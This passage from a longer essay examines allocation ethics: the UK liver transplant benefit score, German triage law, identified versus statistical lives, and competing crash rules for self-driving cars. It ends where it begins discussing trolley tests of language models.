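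NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines a patient's transplant benefit as the difference between expected survival with a particular liver and expected survival without a transplant. A working group recommended this measure in 2014, after being asked to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it.

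Two simpler options than transplant benefit were to rank patients by need or by utility. Ranking by need puts the patient who would die soonest without a transplant first, even if the transplant would probably fail. Ranking by utility puts the patient who would live longest with a transplant first, even if that patient could safely wait. Transplant benefit takes account of both need and utility. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports a simulation that compared all three with the old system. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life.

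Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the two statistical models behind the score in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. One predicts survival on the waiting list and the other survival after a transplant. The models use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* When a liver becomes available, the computer calculates a score for each patient and offers the liver to the one with the highest. If that patient's doctors decline, the liver is offered to the patient with the next-highest score.

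However, the models look only five years ahead. If S₁(t) is a patient's probability of being alive t years after receiving the liver, and S₀(t) is the probability of being alive t years from now without one, the score is in effect

B = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

which is the extra time the patient can expect to live during the next five years. Anything after that counts for nothing.

The score does not rank everybody. Patients who will die very soon without a transplant come first, followed by several small groups, such as children with a rare liver cancer and people who also need another organ. Some other patients would score badly because their conditions, such as unbearable itching, ruin their lives without posing a high risk of death, so the computer randomly sends about one liver in ten to a separate list for them. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month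 Review* reports 491 such livers out of 4,910. This is a weighted lottery between kinds of need that are hard to compare, and few people seem to find it strange.

### Five years or a lifetime

The choice of five years can decide who gets a liver. Suppose Helen is 65 and will live one year without a transplant and twelve with one. Amir is 30 and will live three years without a transplant and forty with one.

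| Period counted | Helen's gain in years | Amir's gain in years | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | Helen |
| 10 years | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 | Helen |
| 20 years | 12 − 1 = 11 | 20 − 3 = 17 | Amir |
| Whole life | 12 − 1 = 11 | 40 − 3 = 37 | Amir |

The ranking reverses at 14 years. Over five years Amir's transplant looks less useful because he would have survived most of that period anyway, and the 35 years he would gain afterwards don't count.

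Counting deaths instead of years does not avoid the problem. If no other liver becomes available, Helen will die within two years if Amir gets this one, but neither will die in that time if she gets it. Within 15 years, both will have died if Helen gets the liver, but only Helen will have died if Amir gets it. Since everyone dies eventually, the minimise-deaths rule needs a date by which to count the deaths. This is easy to overlook in a car crash, because the victims usually either die quickly or survive for years.

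There is a good argument for putting Helen first, because Amir can wait three years and she can't. If another suitable liver arrives in the second year, both will live. But new patients keep joining the list. If somebody like Helen joins every few months, Amir will stay second until he dies, even though each decision to pass over him looked reasonable when the computer made it.

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues add that the second model hardly affects the ranking. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone can expect to live for around four and a half of those years. The score therefore depends mostly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant. This is close to ranking patients by need, although the service adopted the score to account for the benefit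 of the transplant as well.

### Complaints about the score

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned the service that the five-year limit ignored most of the years a young person stood to gain. The developers had chosen five years because they had no data for longer periods, but that choice also determined how much a young person's future counted. Narayanan and colleagues think people examining an algorithm pay too much attention to the facts that go into it and too little to what it predicts.

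In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had discovered the liver transplant score by accident. She could not appeal against it, and her doctors could not override it. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. According to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*, patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and the gap grew to 156 days under the score.

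Some young patients can wait more safely, so a longer wait is not necessarily unfair. A 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* is stronger evidence of unfairness. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by liver charities, quotes the study's finding that the score predicts more benefit for some older patients who are not ill enough to join the list than for many younger patients with severe disease. Urgency alone seems unlikely to explain that.

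The score also wrongly predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) criticised this prediction in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. The developers had built separate models for the two groups from different records, so nobody could see the error by reading either model alone. Cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, and the service revised its estimates in October 2022.

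NHS Blood and Transplant responded to the complaints about age by saying that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system saves lives. Its figures only modestly support the claim that the system saves lives. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has varied between 6% and 12%, but the pandemic disrupted transplants in some of those years, which makes the comparison difficult. Death rates also became more equal across age groups after 2018, which matters because the older system also disadvantaged some patients.

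A review committee has since recommended substantial changes. In its September 2025 *NLOS* response to the draft report, PSC Support endorsed a score that measures need more broadly, including quality of life, and a rule against using age as an unadjusted variable. It also backed an appeals process and a tool that would let patients see their own scores. The committee had finished its work by December 2025, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) named Ian Rowe, one of the critics of the cancer model, as joint leader of the work to implement the changes. According to the service's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025), its statisticians were still examining the changes' likely effects. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked most adults by transplant benefit.

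Even if age were dropped from the calculation, someone would still have to decide what the score should measure. If it measured only need, Helen would still come before Amir, because she has less time left. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting better data, or adjusting the ranking until the recipients' ages match what society considers fair. The second suggestion at least makes the moral choice explicit, but someone then has to decide how many years of Helen's life are worth giving up for Amir's.

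### Germany's law on intensive care

German lawmakers deliberately chose a short time horizon for judging patients' chances of survival. When Covid-19 arrived, no German statute governed triage, the ranking of patients when hospitals cannot treat them all, so doctors relied on guidelines from their professional associations. Nine people with disabilities or serious illnesses complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that those guidelines could put them last.

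On 16 December 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided that parliament had failed to protect disabled people from discrimination. The court feared that doctors under pressure would wrongly take a disability as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive. It accepted ranking patients by their chance of surviving the current illness. Parliament had to pass suitable rules without delay, as noted in CBP's *Stellungnahme an das Bundesverfassungsgericht* (2024), a submission from a Catholic association of disability services.

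Section 5c of the Infection Protection Act came into force a year later. It required doctors to rank patients only by their current and short-term chance of survival, and prohibited them from considering age, disability, frailty, quality of life or longer-term life expectancy. Suppose two patients will die without the last ventilator. An 80-year-old has a 60% chance of surviving with it and would then live for five years, while a 30-year-old has a 50% chance and would then live for fifty. The ventilator would add an average of 3 years to the 80-year-old's life and 25 to the 30-year-old's, but the statute required doctors to give it to the 80-year-old.

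In this case the statute was consistent with the rule of minimising deaths over a short period. It protected older and disabled people from being ranked lower because someone thought their remaining years were worth less, which a ranking by life-years would not do. The protection was incomplete, because a disability that lowers someone's chance of surviving the illness would still lower their rank. Giving every patient an equal chance, as with Taurek's coin toss, would avoid this, but more people would die.

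The statute also forbade doctors to withdraw intensive care from one patient to give it to another. If a patient on a ventilator has a 10% chance of survival, a new patient would have an 80% chance with the same machine, and either would die without it, then leaving the ventilator where it is means 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 expected deaths. Moving it means 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, but the statute did not allow doctors to do so.

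A ventilator in use falls somewhere between a donor liver still in its box and one already transplanted into a patient. It belongs to the hospital and never becomes part of the patient, but he relies on it to stay alive. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in "Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid" (1993) that people who stop giving help they have been providing themselves often merely let someone die, whereas an enemy who unplugged the machine would kill. On that view, doctors who move a ventilator to another patient are distributing help, as they were when they first assigned it. Many German lawyers consider the act killing, which would put it closer to shooting down a hijacked passenger plane. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing that in 2006.

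Both positions have drawbacks. A patient who could lose his ventilator whenever a healthier patient arrived would have little reason to trust the hospital. But if doctors can never move a ventilator, who lives depends on who arrives first. Doctors might also hesitate to start treating someone with poor chances if they could not reconsider when a second patient arrived. The ban probably has some value in protecting people who already rely on treatment, but it does more than prevent discrimination, since it also protects a patient whose chances have collapsed for reasons unrelated to disability.

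Emergency and intensive care doctors challenged the statute, and on 23 September 2025 the Court declared it void for breaching Article 12(1), which protects the freedom to practise an occupation (Bundesgesetzblatt, the official law gazette, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). The Court published its order on 4 November (Library of Congress, *Germany*, 2025). Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) explains that the constitution may in principle allow such a restriction on doctors, but that the federal parliament had no power to enact this one.

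The judges therefore did not decide whether short-term survival was the right criterion or whether doctors may move a ventilator from one patient to another. The Ärztekammer Bremen, which represents the city's doctors, welcomed the result in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for disabled people (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen) called on the sixteen states to agree on uniform rules. The national disability council, the Deutscher Behindertenrat, warned in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) that a person's protection might otherwise depend on where they live. Without a statute, hospitals still have to choose between patients, and those they reject will find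 it harder to know what rule the hospital followed.

### Known people and statistical people

Governments also adopt policies outside hospitals that they know will kill or injure some people. A higher speed limit shortens journeys for millions of people but causes more deaths. For decades, health authorities gave children an oral polio vaccine knowing that its weakened virus would paralyse a very small number of them, because polio would have paralysed far more. Yet no government would pick one healthy child and paralyse her to prevent the same number of cases. Economists call the expected victims of a speed limit or a vaccine "statistical lives" and particular, known people "identified lives".

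Injuring the healthy child is a different kind of act from vaccinating everyone, so the comparison is not quite fair. Choices between two rescues are a better test. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in "The Life You Save May Be Your Own" (1968) that people will send large amounts of money to help a little girl who needs an operation, but will hardly react to news that a few more patients will die because hospitals are underfunded.

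Experiments suggest that people give more to a victim who has already been selected, even when they know nothing about that person. In "Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim" (2003), Deborah Small and George Loewenstein gave participants money, took it back from some of them at random, and let the others share what they had kept with one of the losers. Participants gave more when the experimenters had already drawn the loser's number than when they were about to draw it, although the participants never learned who the loser was. It is hard to think of a moral reason for that difference, so it looks like a bias.

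The philosopher Caspar Hare argues in "Obligations to Merely Statistical People" (2012) that we have obligations to people whose deaths we could prevent, even when there is no fact about who they are. For example, if a government lowers a speed limit, slightly different cars will be on every stretch of road at every moment. Ten fewer people may die, but there may be no fact about which ten would otherwise have died. Their claims may be weaker because there is nobody in particular to make them, but Hare seems right that we have obligations to them. If a contaminated drug would kill some of a hospital's patients, the hospital has reason enough to stop using it, whoever those patients would have been.

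The other explanation is that people care about sharing risk fairly, and that the victims' names don't matter in themselves. The cyclists could also complain of an unfair share of risk when cars always swerved into them. A speed limit exposes everyone to a small risk in return for faster journeys. If officials chose the same number of victims beforehand, those few would suffer all the harm and get none of the benefit.

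Knowing who is at risk can also make it possible to protect them. Doctors do not give the oral polio vaccine to children with serious immune disorders, because the live virus is much more likely to harm them. If doctors knew which other children the vaccine would paralyse, they would not give it to them either, and the rest could still have it. When protecting a known child requires so little, people can refuse to harm her without valuing her above an unknown one.

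The argument from fair shares of risk justifies the speed limit better than it justifies the liver score. The working group in 2014 could not have named Sarah Meredith, but before the scheme started the patient group could already describe the people who would lose. Someone who needs a liver at 30 is disadvantaged by the rule now and, without a transplant, will never reach the age at which it would help. This is a problem even though the rule could be defended as treating everyone alike over a whole life, since today's young people will benefit from it when they are old.

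The bias can also distort attempts to fix a rule. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children in the United Kingdom had been waiting five times longer than adults for a heart, partly because they ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. After pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced in December 2026 that it would give children much higher priority. The change may well be right, since the old rule was hard to justify to a child. But it does not increase the supply of hearts, so some adults will wait longer, and they could not take part in the campaign because they do not yet know who they are.

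## Rules written for self-driving cars

Unlike a transplant service, which passes over patients who were already dying, a car that swerves may kill somebody who was in no danger. Germany was the first country to write general rules for that situation. Its transport minister appointed fourteen experts in 2016, and the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules the following summer. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. The other members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a motoring club and a consumer federation. According to *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, TUM's interview with the business ethicist and commission member Christoph Lütge, the group spent ten months on the subject and tried out the cars.

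### What the commission decided

The commission wanted above all to prevent forced choices. It said that cars should drive defensively and that the state should license them only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. If a crash becomes unavoidable, rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The commission admitted that this rule could go wrong, since damaging property might cause an oil spill or black out a city. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

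The commission was less willing to generalise about choices between lives. Under rule 8, the decision in a genuine dilemma depends on the particular situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. A driver who kills one person to save several others is acting unlawfully but may not be culpable. Courts judge this afterwards, considering any special circumstances, and the commission warned that programmers can't readily turn such judgements into instructions. It proposed that a public agency study real accidents and pass on the lessons.

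The commission also worried about who makes the decision. A driver on a hillside road who comes upon children playing could steer over the cliff or risk killing them. If a programmer has already chosen for him, he no longer makes the decision himself, even if it is the right one. This is a reasonable concern about the driver, but it matters less for the children, because somebody else decides what happens to them in either case.

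Rule 9 contains four instructions for unavoidable accidents:

1. Nobody may distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution.
2. Nobody may offset victims against one another.
3. General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable".
4. People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

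The ban on ranking people by personal features reflects the idea of human dignity in Germany's constitution, which gives everyone equal worth. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) points out in *Tod durch Algorithmus* that people could therefore see a law that let algorithms make life-and-death decisions as approval of the view that some lives are worth more than others.

The ban on offsetting is harder to reconcile with the permission for general programming. Suppose a car is about to hit three people and could turn and hit two others instead. The ban seems to forbid turning, because the survival of three people would make up for the deaths of two, but the permission seems to allow it, because turning reduces the number of victims.

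### Where the members disagreed

In explaining rule 9, the commission alternates between these two positions. It begins with the judgment against shooting down hijacked aircraft and tells lawmakers to respect it. It then argues that programming a car is different because nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. Minimising their number could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. Such programming would have been "also in the interests of those sacrificed before they were identifiable". The commission compares it to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

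This is the argument from everyone's advantage, and it depends on the words "in equal measure", since a rule that put cyclists at greater risk to benefit everyone else would not meet the condition. But the commission refused to draw the obvious conclusion even when the condition holds. In the next paragraph, it calls any killing by a self-driving car wrong without exception and says that nobody has a duty of solidarity to die for others. In the paragraph after that, it suggests that things may be different when several lives are already in imminent danger, and that it would then seem reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people. The members could not agree on this and recommended further research.

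One way to reconcile these paragraphs is to distinguish people who are already in danger from people who are not. On this reading, a car with failed brakes that is about to hit five people should steer so that it hits only two of them, if it can. If it could save all five only by turning into two people at the side of the road, it should not. This works better than saying that programmers may consider numbers in general but cars may not count people in an actual crash, because a program that favours smaller groups has to count people when the crash happens. It also makes sense of the ban on sacrificing uninvolved people, though the commission did not say who counts as involved.

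The commission was clearer about passengers. It thought that the law could not require them to give up their lives for others, but that they must not save themselves at the expense of uninvolved people. This leaves open what a car should do when its passenger and a pedestrian who has stepped into the road are both at risk.

The commission compared crash software to an airbag to explain why manufacturers would not be liable for every killing by a car, even if every one is wrong. A death from an airbag that inflates improperly is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected of it to make the airbag safe. The comparison fits a car whose sensors fail, but not one that steers into two people as programmed, because the airbag has malfunctioned and that car has not.

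### What became law

In 2021 the German parliament added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. It requires cars with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one thing or another, the system must take account of their importance and put human life first. If the choice is between lives, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. Parliament thus adopted rule 7 and the first instruction in rule 9, but left out the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people.

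A year later the transport ministry, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (2022), issued a decree on how such cars must work. A Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would give priority to the people inside. When a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside, the decree forbids the manufacturer to treat the protection of those people as less important, so a company can't sell cars that put their occupants first. But the decree doesn't put the people outside first either, so it doesn't settle a choice between one occupant and one pedestrian. Parliament last amended the decree in May 2026.

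The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated vehicles to brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions, and to minimise risks to their occupants and other road users. It bans weighting people by personal characteristics and forbids manufacturers to prioritise occupants over people outside the vehicle. Manufacturers must also consider how vulnerable the road users involved are.

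| | Ranking by personal features | Occupants and people outside | Hitting two people to spare three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German commission, 2017 | Forbidden | Occupants need not die for others but must not sacrifice the uninvolved | Offsetting forbidden, general programming to reduce injuries allowed |
| Section 1e, 2021 | Forbidden | No rule | No rule beyond avoiding and reducing harm |
| German decree, 2022 | No further rule | People outside must not count for less | No rule |
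| EU regulation, 2022 | Forbidden | People outside must not count for less | No rule beyond minimising risks |

An engineer could read section 1e as an instruction to hit the two, because two deaths are less harm than three and the size of a group is not a personal characteristic. A constitutional lawyer could reply that turning the car would violate the two people's dignity, just as shooting down an airliner violates that of its passengers. The section's wording favours neither reading. The European duty to minimise risks is just as unclear, since it could mean the total risk or the risk to each person. In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission considered such dilemmas, but it declined to prescribe an answer and recommended involving the public.

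A more definite rule applies to less advanced cars. According to a 2026 explanation by the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, a Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but needs the driver to take over when it reaches its limits, while a Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe state. Level 3 cars come under United Nations Regulation 157. Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico* that the regulation lets a car steer around an imminent collision only if steering is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. A Level 3 car would therefore have to brake and hit the three people if it could miss them only by turning into the two.

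Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral researcher, thinks this rule will influence the design of more advanced cars. He argues that section 1e leads to much the same result, because steering away is justified only if the car can predict well enough that this will reduce harm. This is plausible when the car would have to leave the road, where it might roll over or hit someone it had not detected. But if the car could predict the outcome reliably, section 1e would no longer be a reason to brake, and the question about the two and the three would arise again.

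The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. The Act gives no instructions about forced choices. In the summer of 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain, and it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

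Careful drivers are a useful standard for speed and following distance, but less so for forced choices, because even a careful driver would have no time to compare two groups of people, and people disagree about what he should do if he had time. The aim of safer roads also does not settle who should bear the remaining risk. Hölzer warns that a system designed to reduce crashes could shift danger from occupants to people outside the car. If 1,000 occupants and 1,000 pedestrians died each year, and self-driving cars changed these figures to 300 and 1,200, the roads would be safer overall but more dangerous for pedestrians.

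### Comparing risks instead of lives

Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argues that cars usually compare chances of avoiding harm rather than comparing lives. If so, Germany might be able to keep its ban on offsetting lives and still let cars protect the larger group.

Describing the outcomes as risks does little to settle what the car should do. For example, a car can brake in its lane, which gives each of three pedestrians a 20% chance of dying, or steer to the side, which gives one cyclist a 50% chance.

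| | Brake towards three pedestrians | Steer towards one cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Highest risk to any one person | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that somebody dies, if the risks are independent | 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% | 50% |

A car programmed to minimise expected deaths steers towards the cyclist, while one programmed to protect the person at greatest risk, or to minimise the chance of any death, brakes towards the pedestrians. Whoever chooses between these rules faces the same question about adding up harms to different people as someone choosing between certain deaths. Over a thousand such crashes, about 600 pedestrians would die if the cars braked and about 500 cyclists if they steered. A regulator choosing between the rules would know these totals, even though each car's decision would rest only on probabilities.

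The uncertainty matters to the people in danger. A pedestrian with an 80% chance of survival is much better off than someone a car is certain to kill, and the risk to him may be easier to justify. But a cyclist with a 50% chance of dying faces far more than the small risks everyone accepts by going out, and calling it a risk does not make it acceptable to him.

The car's estimates may also be wrong. Hölzer notes that current systems cannot always count the people in front of them, and that children are harder to detect because they are small. If the sensors mistook a litter bin for the third pedestrian, the true figure for braking would be 0.4 expected deaths, and the car would endanger the cyclist needlessly. Because both totals are uncertain, a difference of 0.1 between them is a weak reason to steer into somebody.

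Better estimates would create another problem, because a person's chance of surviving a collision depends partly on age and health. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians, and at that speed a man of 80 would have a 60% chance of dying and a man of 25 a 30% chance. A program that minimises expected deaths would hit the younger man. It would use age only to predict survival, not to judge whose life is worth more, but the younger man would still be hit because of his age. German and European law forbid weighting by personal characteristics, which seems to rule this out. Yet the European regulation also requires manufacturers to consider vulnerability. They could perhaps satisfy both provisions by considering whether someone is on foot, on a bicycle or in a car, and ignoring the person's physical characteristics. This would be easy to program, but it would make the car's predictions less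 accurate and sometimes lead to more deaths.

### Protecting the worst-off person

The philosopher Derek Leben defended a rule for choosing a self-driving car's path in "A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles" (2017). The car estimates each person's chance of survival on each path and takes the path where the lowest chance is highest. If two paths tie, it compares the next-lowest chances. Leben based the rule on the cautious choice that Rawls expected people to make behind the veil of ignorance.

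In the example, the lowest chance of survival is 80% if the car brakes and 50% if it steers, so the car brakes. Leben's rule can also save the larger group, without adding up losses. If a car will certainly kill either five people or one, the worst-off person has no chance of survival on either path, but the next-worst-off person dies if the car hits the five and lives if it hits the one, so the car saves the five.

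Geoff Keeling objected in 2018 that Leben's rule gives far too much weight to the person who is worst off. In an extreme example, one path gives a single person a 51% chance of death, and another gives a hundred people a 50% chance each. Under Leben's rule, the car takes the second path, which lowers the highest individual risk by one percentage point but raises the expected number of deaths from about 0.5 to 50. Someone who had an equal chance of being any of the 101 people would have a risk of about 0.5% on the first path and 49.5% on the second. Leben could answer that people behind Rawls's veil are not allowed to use such odds, but there is little reason to exclude the number of people on the road when the car has already counted them.

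Leben's rule also shares a fault with the minimise-deaths rule, since both would make a car hit a motorcyclist who is wearing a helmet rather than one who isn't.

Instead of choosing between the total and the worst-off person, a designer could give weight to both. Maximilian Geisslinger, Lütge and three colleagues proposed this in a TUM paper, *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021). Their planner gives each possible path a cost that depends on the probability and severity of harm to everyone nearby, and the car takes the path with the lowest cost. In simplified form, the cost is

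w₁ × total risk + w₂ × burden on the worst-off person + w₃ × differences between people's risks

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ say how much each consideration matters. A later version, which Geisslinger and two colleagues published in 2023, also considers who is responsible for the danger and sets a maximum acceptable risk.

The choice of weights can determine who is hit. Suppose, for simplicity, that the planner ignores differences between people's risks and gives the total risk a weight of w and the highest individual risk a weight of 1 − w. Braking then scores 0.6w + 0.2(1 − w), or 0.2 + 0.4w, and steering towards the cyclist scores 0.5. The car takes the action with the lower score, so it brakes if w is below 0.75 and steers if w is above 0.75. A designer who changed w from 0.74 to 0.76 would move the danger from the three pedestrians to the cyclist, and it is hard to see how she could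 justify the change to the cyclist.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the 2023 planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and examined how its principles distributed risk among road users. The tests show that one program can apply all of these principles together in many kinds of traffic, but not which weights are right, since a program with different weights would distribute the risk differently and work just as well.

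The planner is more convincing for ordinary driving than for forced choices. A car that overtakes a cyclist while a lorry approaches has to decide how much room to give each, and it can slow down and wait if no path keeps everyone's risk below the maximum. Cars make such decisions all the time, and a fair way of sharing small risks could matter much more than any rule for rare emergencies. In a forced choice, every path may exceed the maximum, and the limit then gives no reason to prefer one.

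### Keeping the car in its lane

Other proposals avoid the problem of weights by not comparing everyone's risks. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should brake and stay in its lane unless it can swerve without putting anyone else at risk. He thinks this holds even if it is right to turn the trolley in Switch.

In Lawlor's main example, a woman runs across the road in front of a car and reaches the far lane safely. Five friends follow her too late and are now in the car's path, while a seventh person waits on the pavement. The car cannot stop in time. It can brake and hit the five, swerve into the far lane and hit the woman, or swerve onto the pavement and hit the person who waited. Most people would immediately reject swerving onto the pavement, although it would kill only one person. In a trolley case with five people on one track and one person on each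 of two others, there would be no obvious reason to rule out either track with one person.

Lawlor explains this by treating pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands as safe spaces, which cars must not enter if they would endanger someone there. More broadly, he thinks people are in a safe space unless they are somewhere they should not be. The woman who crossed first is therefore in a safe space too, since her lane was clear and she had judged the traffic correctly. If cars swerved to save the larger group, her friends could get her killed by following her.

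Lawlor avoids arguing that the five are to blame for their own danger, because a gust of wind might have blown them into the road, and a car could hardly tell the difference. In another of his cases, a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light, and a car can avoid them only by swerving into a cyclist in the cycle lane. Although the passenger has done nothing wrong, Lawlor thinks the car should brake and hit the motorcycle, because the motorcyclist was responsible for keeping her passenger out of danger and the car is responsible for staying out of the cycle lane.

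Being in a safe space limits what a car may do to someone but does not entitle them to rescue. If another vehicle is about to mount the pavement and kill two pedestrians, a self-driving car does not have to block it at the risk of its own passenger's life. Lawlor counts the inside of the car as a safe space too, so the car should not drive off a cliff to spare five people who have run into the road. His rule also stops a car from swerving into someone else to save its passengers, so it does not seem to favour occupants in the way the German decree forbids.

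Lawlor adds that staying in lane makes traffic predictable. Careful people can then protect themselves by keeping to the pavement and crossing at safe places, whereas a rule that counts lives would expose them to other people's recklessness. People would also have more reason to be careful if cars stayed in lane, which might even reduce deaths. This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would be safer if cars swerved, but it doesn't help people blown into the road by the wind.

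The rule can greatly increase the expected number of deaths when swerving would be only slightly dangerous. In a case Lawlor adapts from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, a lorry appears in front of a car with five passengers. If the car stays on course, it has a 90% chance of a collision, which would give each passenger a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, it has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian, who would then have a 10% chance of dying. Staying on course means 5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.8 expected deaths, and swerving means 0.01. Lawlor thinks the car should stay on course because a 1% risk of death is far from negligible, but he does not say how small a risk would be negligible.

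This is very hard to accept, because Lawlor's rule allows 180 times as many expected deaths. He can't defend it by refusing to add up different people's risks, since each passenger faces a 36% chance of death and the pedestrian only 1%. Lawlor replies that a surgeon may not perform a procedure on a healthy man without his consent if it has a 1% chance of killing him, even to save five patients. But operating without the man's consent would be wrong even if the procedure were perfectly safe, because his body is his own. The 1% risk is therefore not the main thing wrong with the operation, so the comparison gives little reason to accept his rule for a car that will probably miss the pedestrian altogether.

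Hölzer also thinks braking should be the default, but bases this on the limits of the technology. Other road users may react unpredictably when a car swerves, and the car may hit people it did not detect. His argument allows exceptions as cars improve, and it would probably let a car avoid the lorry if engineers could trust the estimate of 1%. His position is therefore easier to accept than Lawlor's rule, but it gives the person on the pavement less lasting protection.

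### Sparing people who are not involved

In "Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars" (2018), Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White distinguish people involved in a crash from people who are not, and propose that a car should minimise harm only among those involved. They defend this distinction with Foot's contrast between duties not to harm and duties to help, and by arguing that people already in danger have a weaker claim against bearing the harm than people who are not.

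Hübner and White's proposal resembles the fourth instruction in the German commission's rule 9, but differs from Lawlor's rule when a car is already skidding towards six people. Their proposal can allow the car to steer into one of them to spare the other five, whereas Lawlor's rule would keep it on course.

The table shows the expected deaths under each of the four rules, assuming that the pedestrians in the earlier example are in the car's lane, the cyclist is not involved, and everyone the skidding car hits will die.

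| Rule | Three pedestrians or one cyclist | Lorry or one pedestrian on the pavement | Skid towards six people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Protect the worst-off person (Leben) | 0.6 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Do not swerve into others (Lawlor) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Spare the uninvolved (Hübner and White) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1 |

Hübner and White's rule avoids the worst result of Lawlor's in the skid case, but if it has no exception for small risks, it leads to the same result in the lorry case. It also puts the safety of one person on the pavement ahead of that of any number of people in the road. This priority is easier to defend when the swerve would probably kill that person than when it would expose him to a 1% risk. A rule that let cars impose small risks on uninvolved people, but never large ones, would avoid the most implausible result and still keep cars from deliberately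 driving into them. Someone would have to choose the limit, which would raise the same problems as any other risk threshold.

The other difficulty is deciding who is involved. If everyone the car could reach is involved, the person on the pavement loses his protection. If only people directly in the car's path are involved, the rule is much the same as Lawlor's. A sensible definition would include people the car is already likely to hit, but a skidding car may have some chance of hitting almost anyone nearby. Suppose it has a 30% chance of hitting a cyclist and could certainly save a larger group by steering into him. The car is allowed to steer into him if the programmer counts people as involved once their risk reaches 20%, but not if she sets the threshold at 40%.

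## What trolley tests show about people and machines

Lawlor, Leben and their critics test rules for self-driving cars on invented crashes, and many engineers think such crashes have little to do with real cars. How much this objection matters depends on what the invented cases are used for. Philosophers use trolley cases to test moral principles, psychologists use them to survey opinion, and computer scientists use them to examine language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

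| Purpose | What would count as passing | Must the case be realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a principle | The principle gives an answer people still accept after thinking it over | No, if the case isolates the feature in dispute |
| Surveying opinion | A fair sample of people would give similar answers under other reasonable wordings | Only if the results will guide real decisions |
| Examining a machine | The machine meets a standard fixed beforehand, including in unfamiliar cases | Enough for the results to predict what the machine does in use |

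The minimise-deaths rule fails the Transplant case, even if no surgeon ever faces that choice, because hardly anyone can accept its answer. Survey participants cannot fail in this way, since the psychologist only wants to know what they think. A machine fails only if its answers fall short of a standard that somebody has chosen and can defend. Agreement with most people is one possible standard, but a poor one if most people are wrong.

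### Whether such crashes happen

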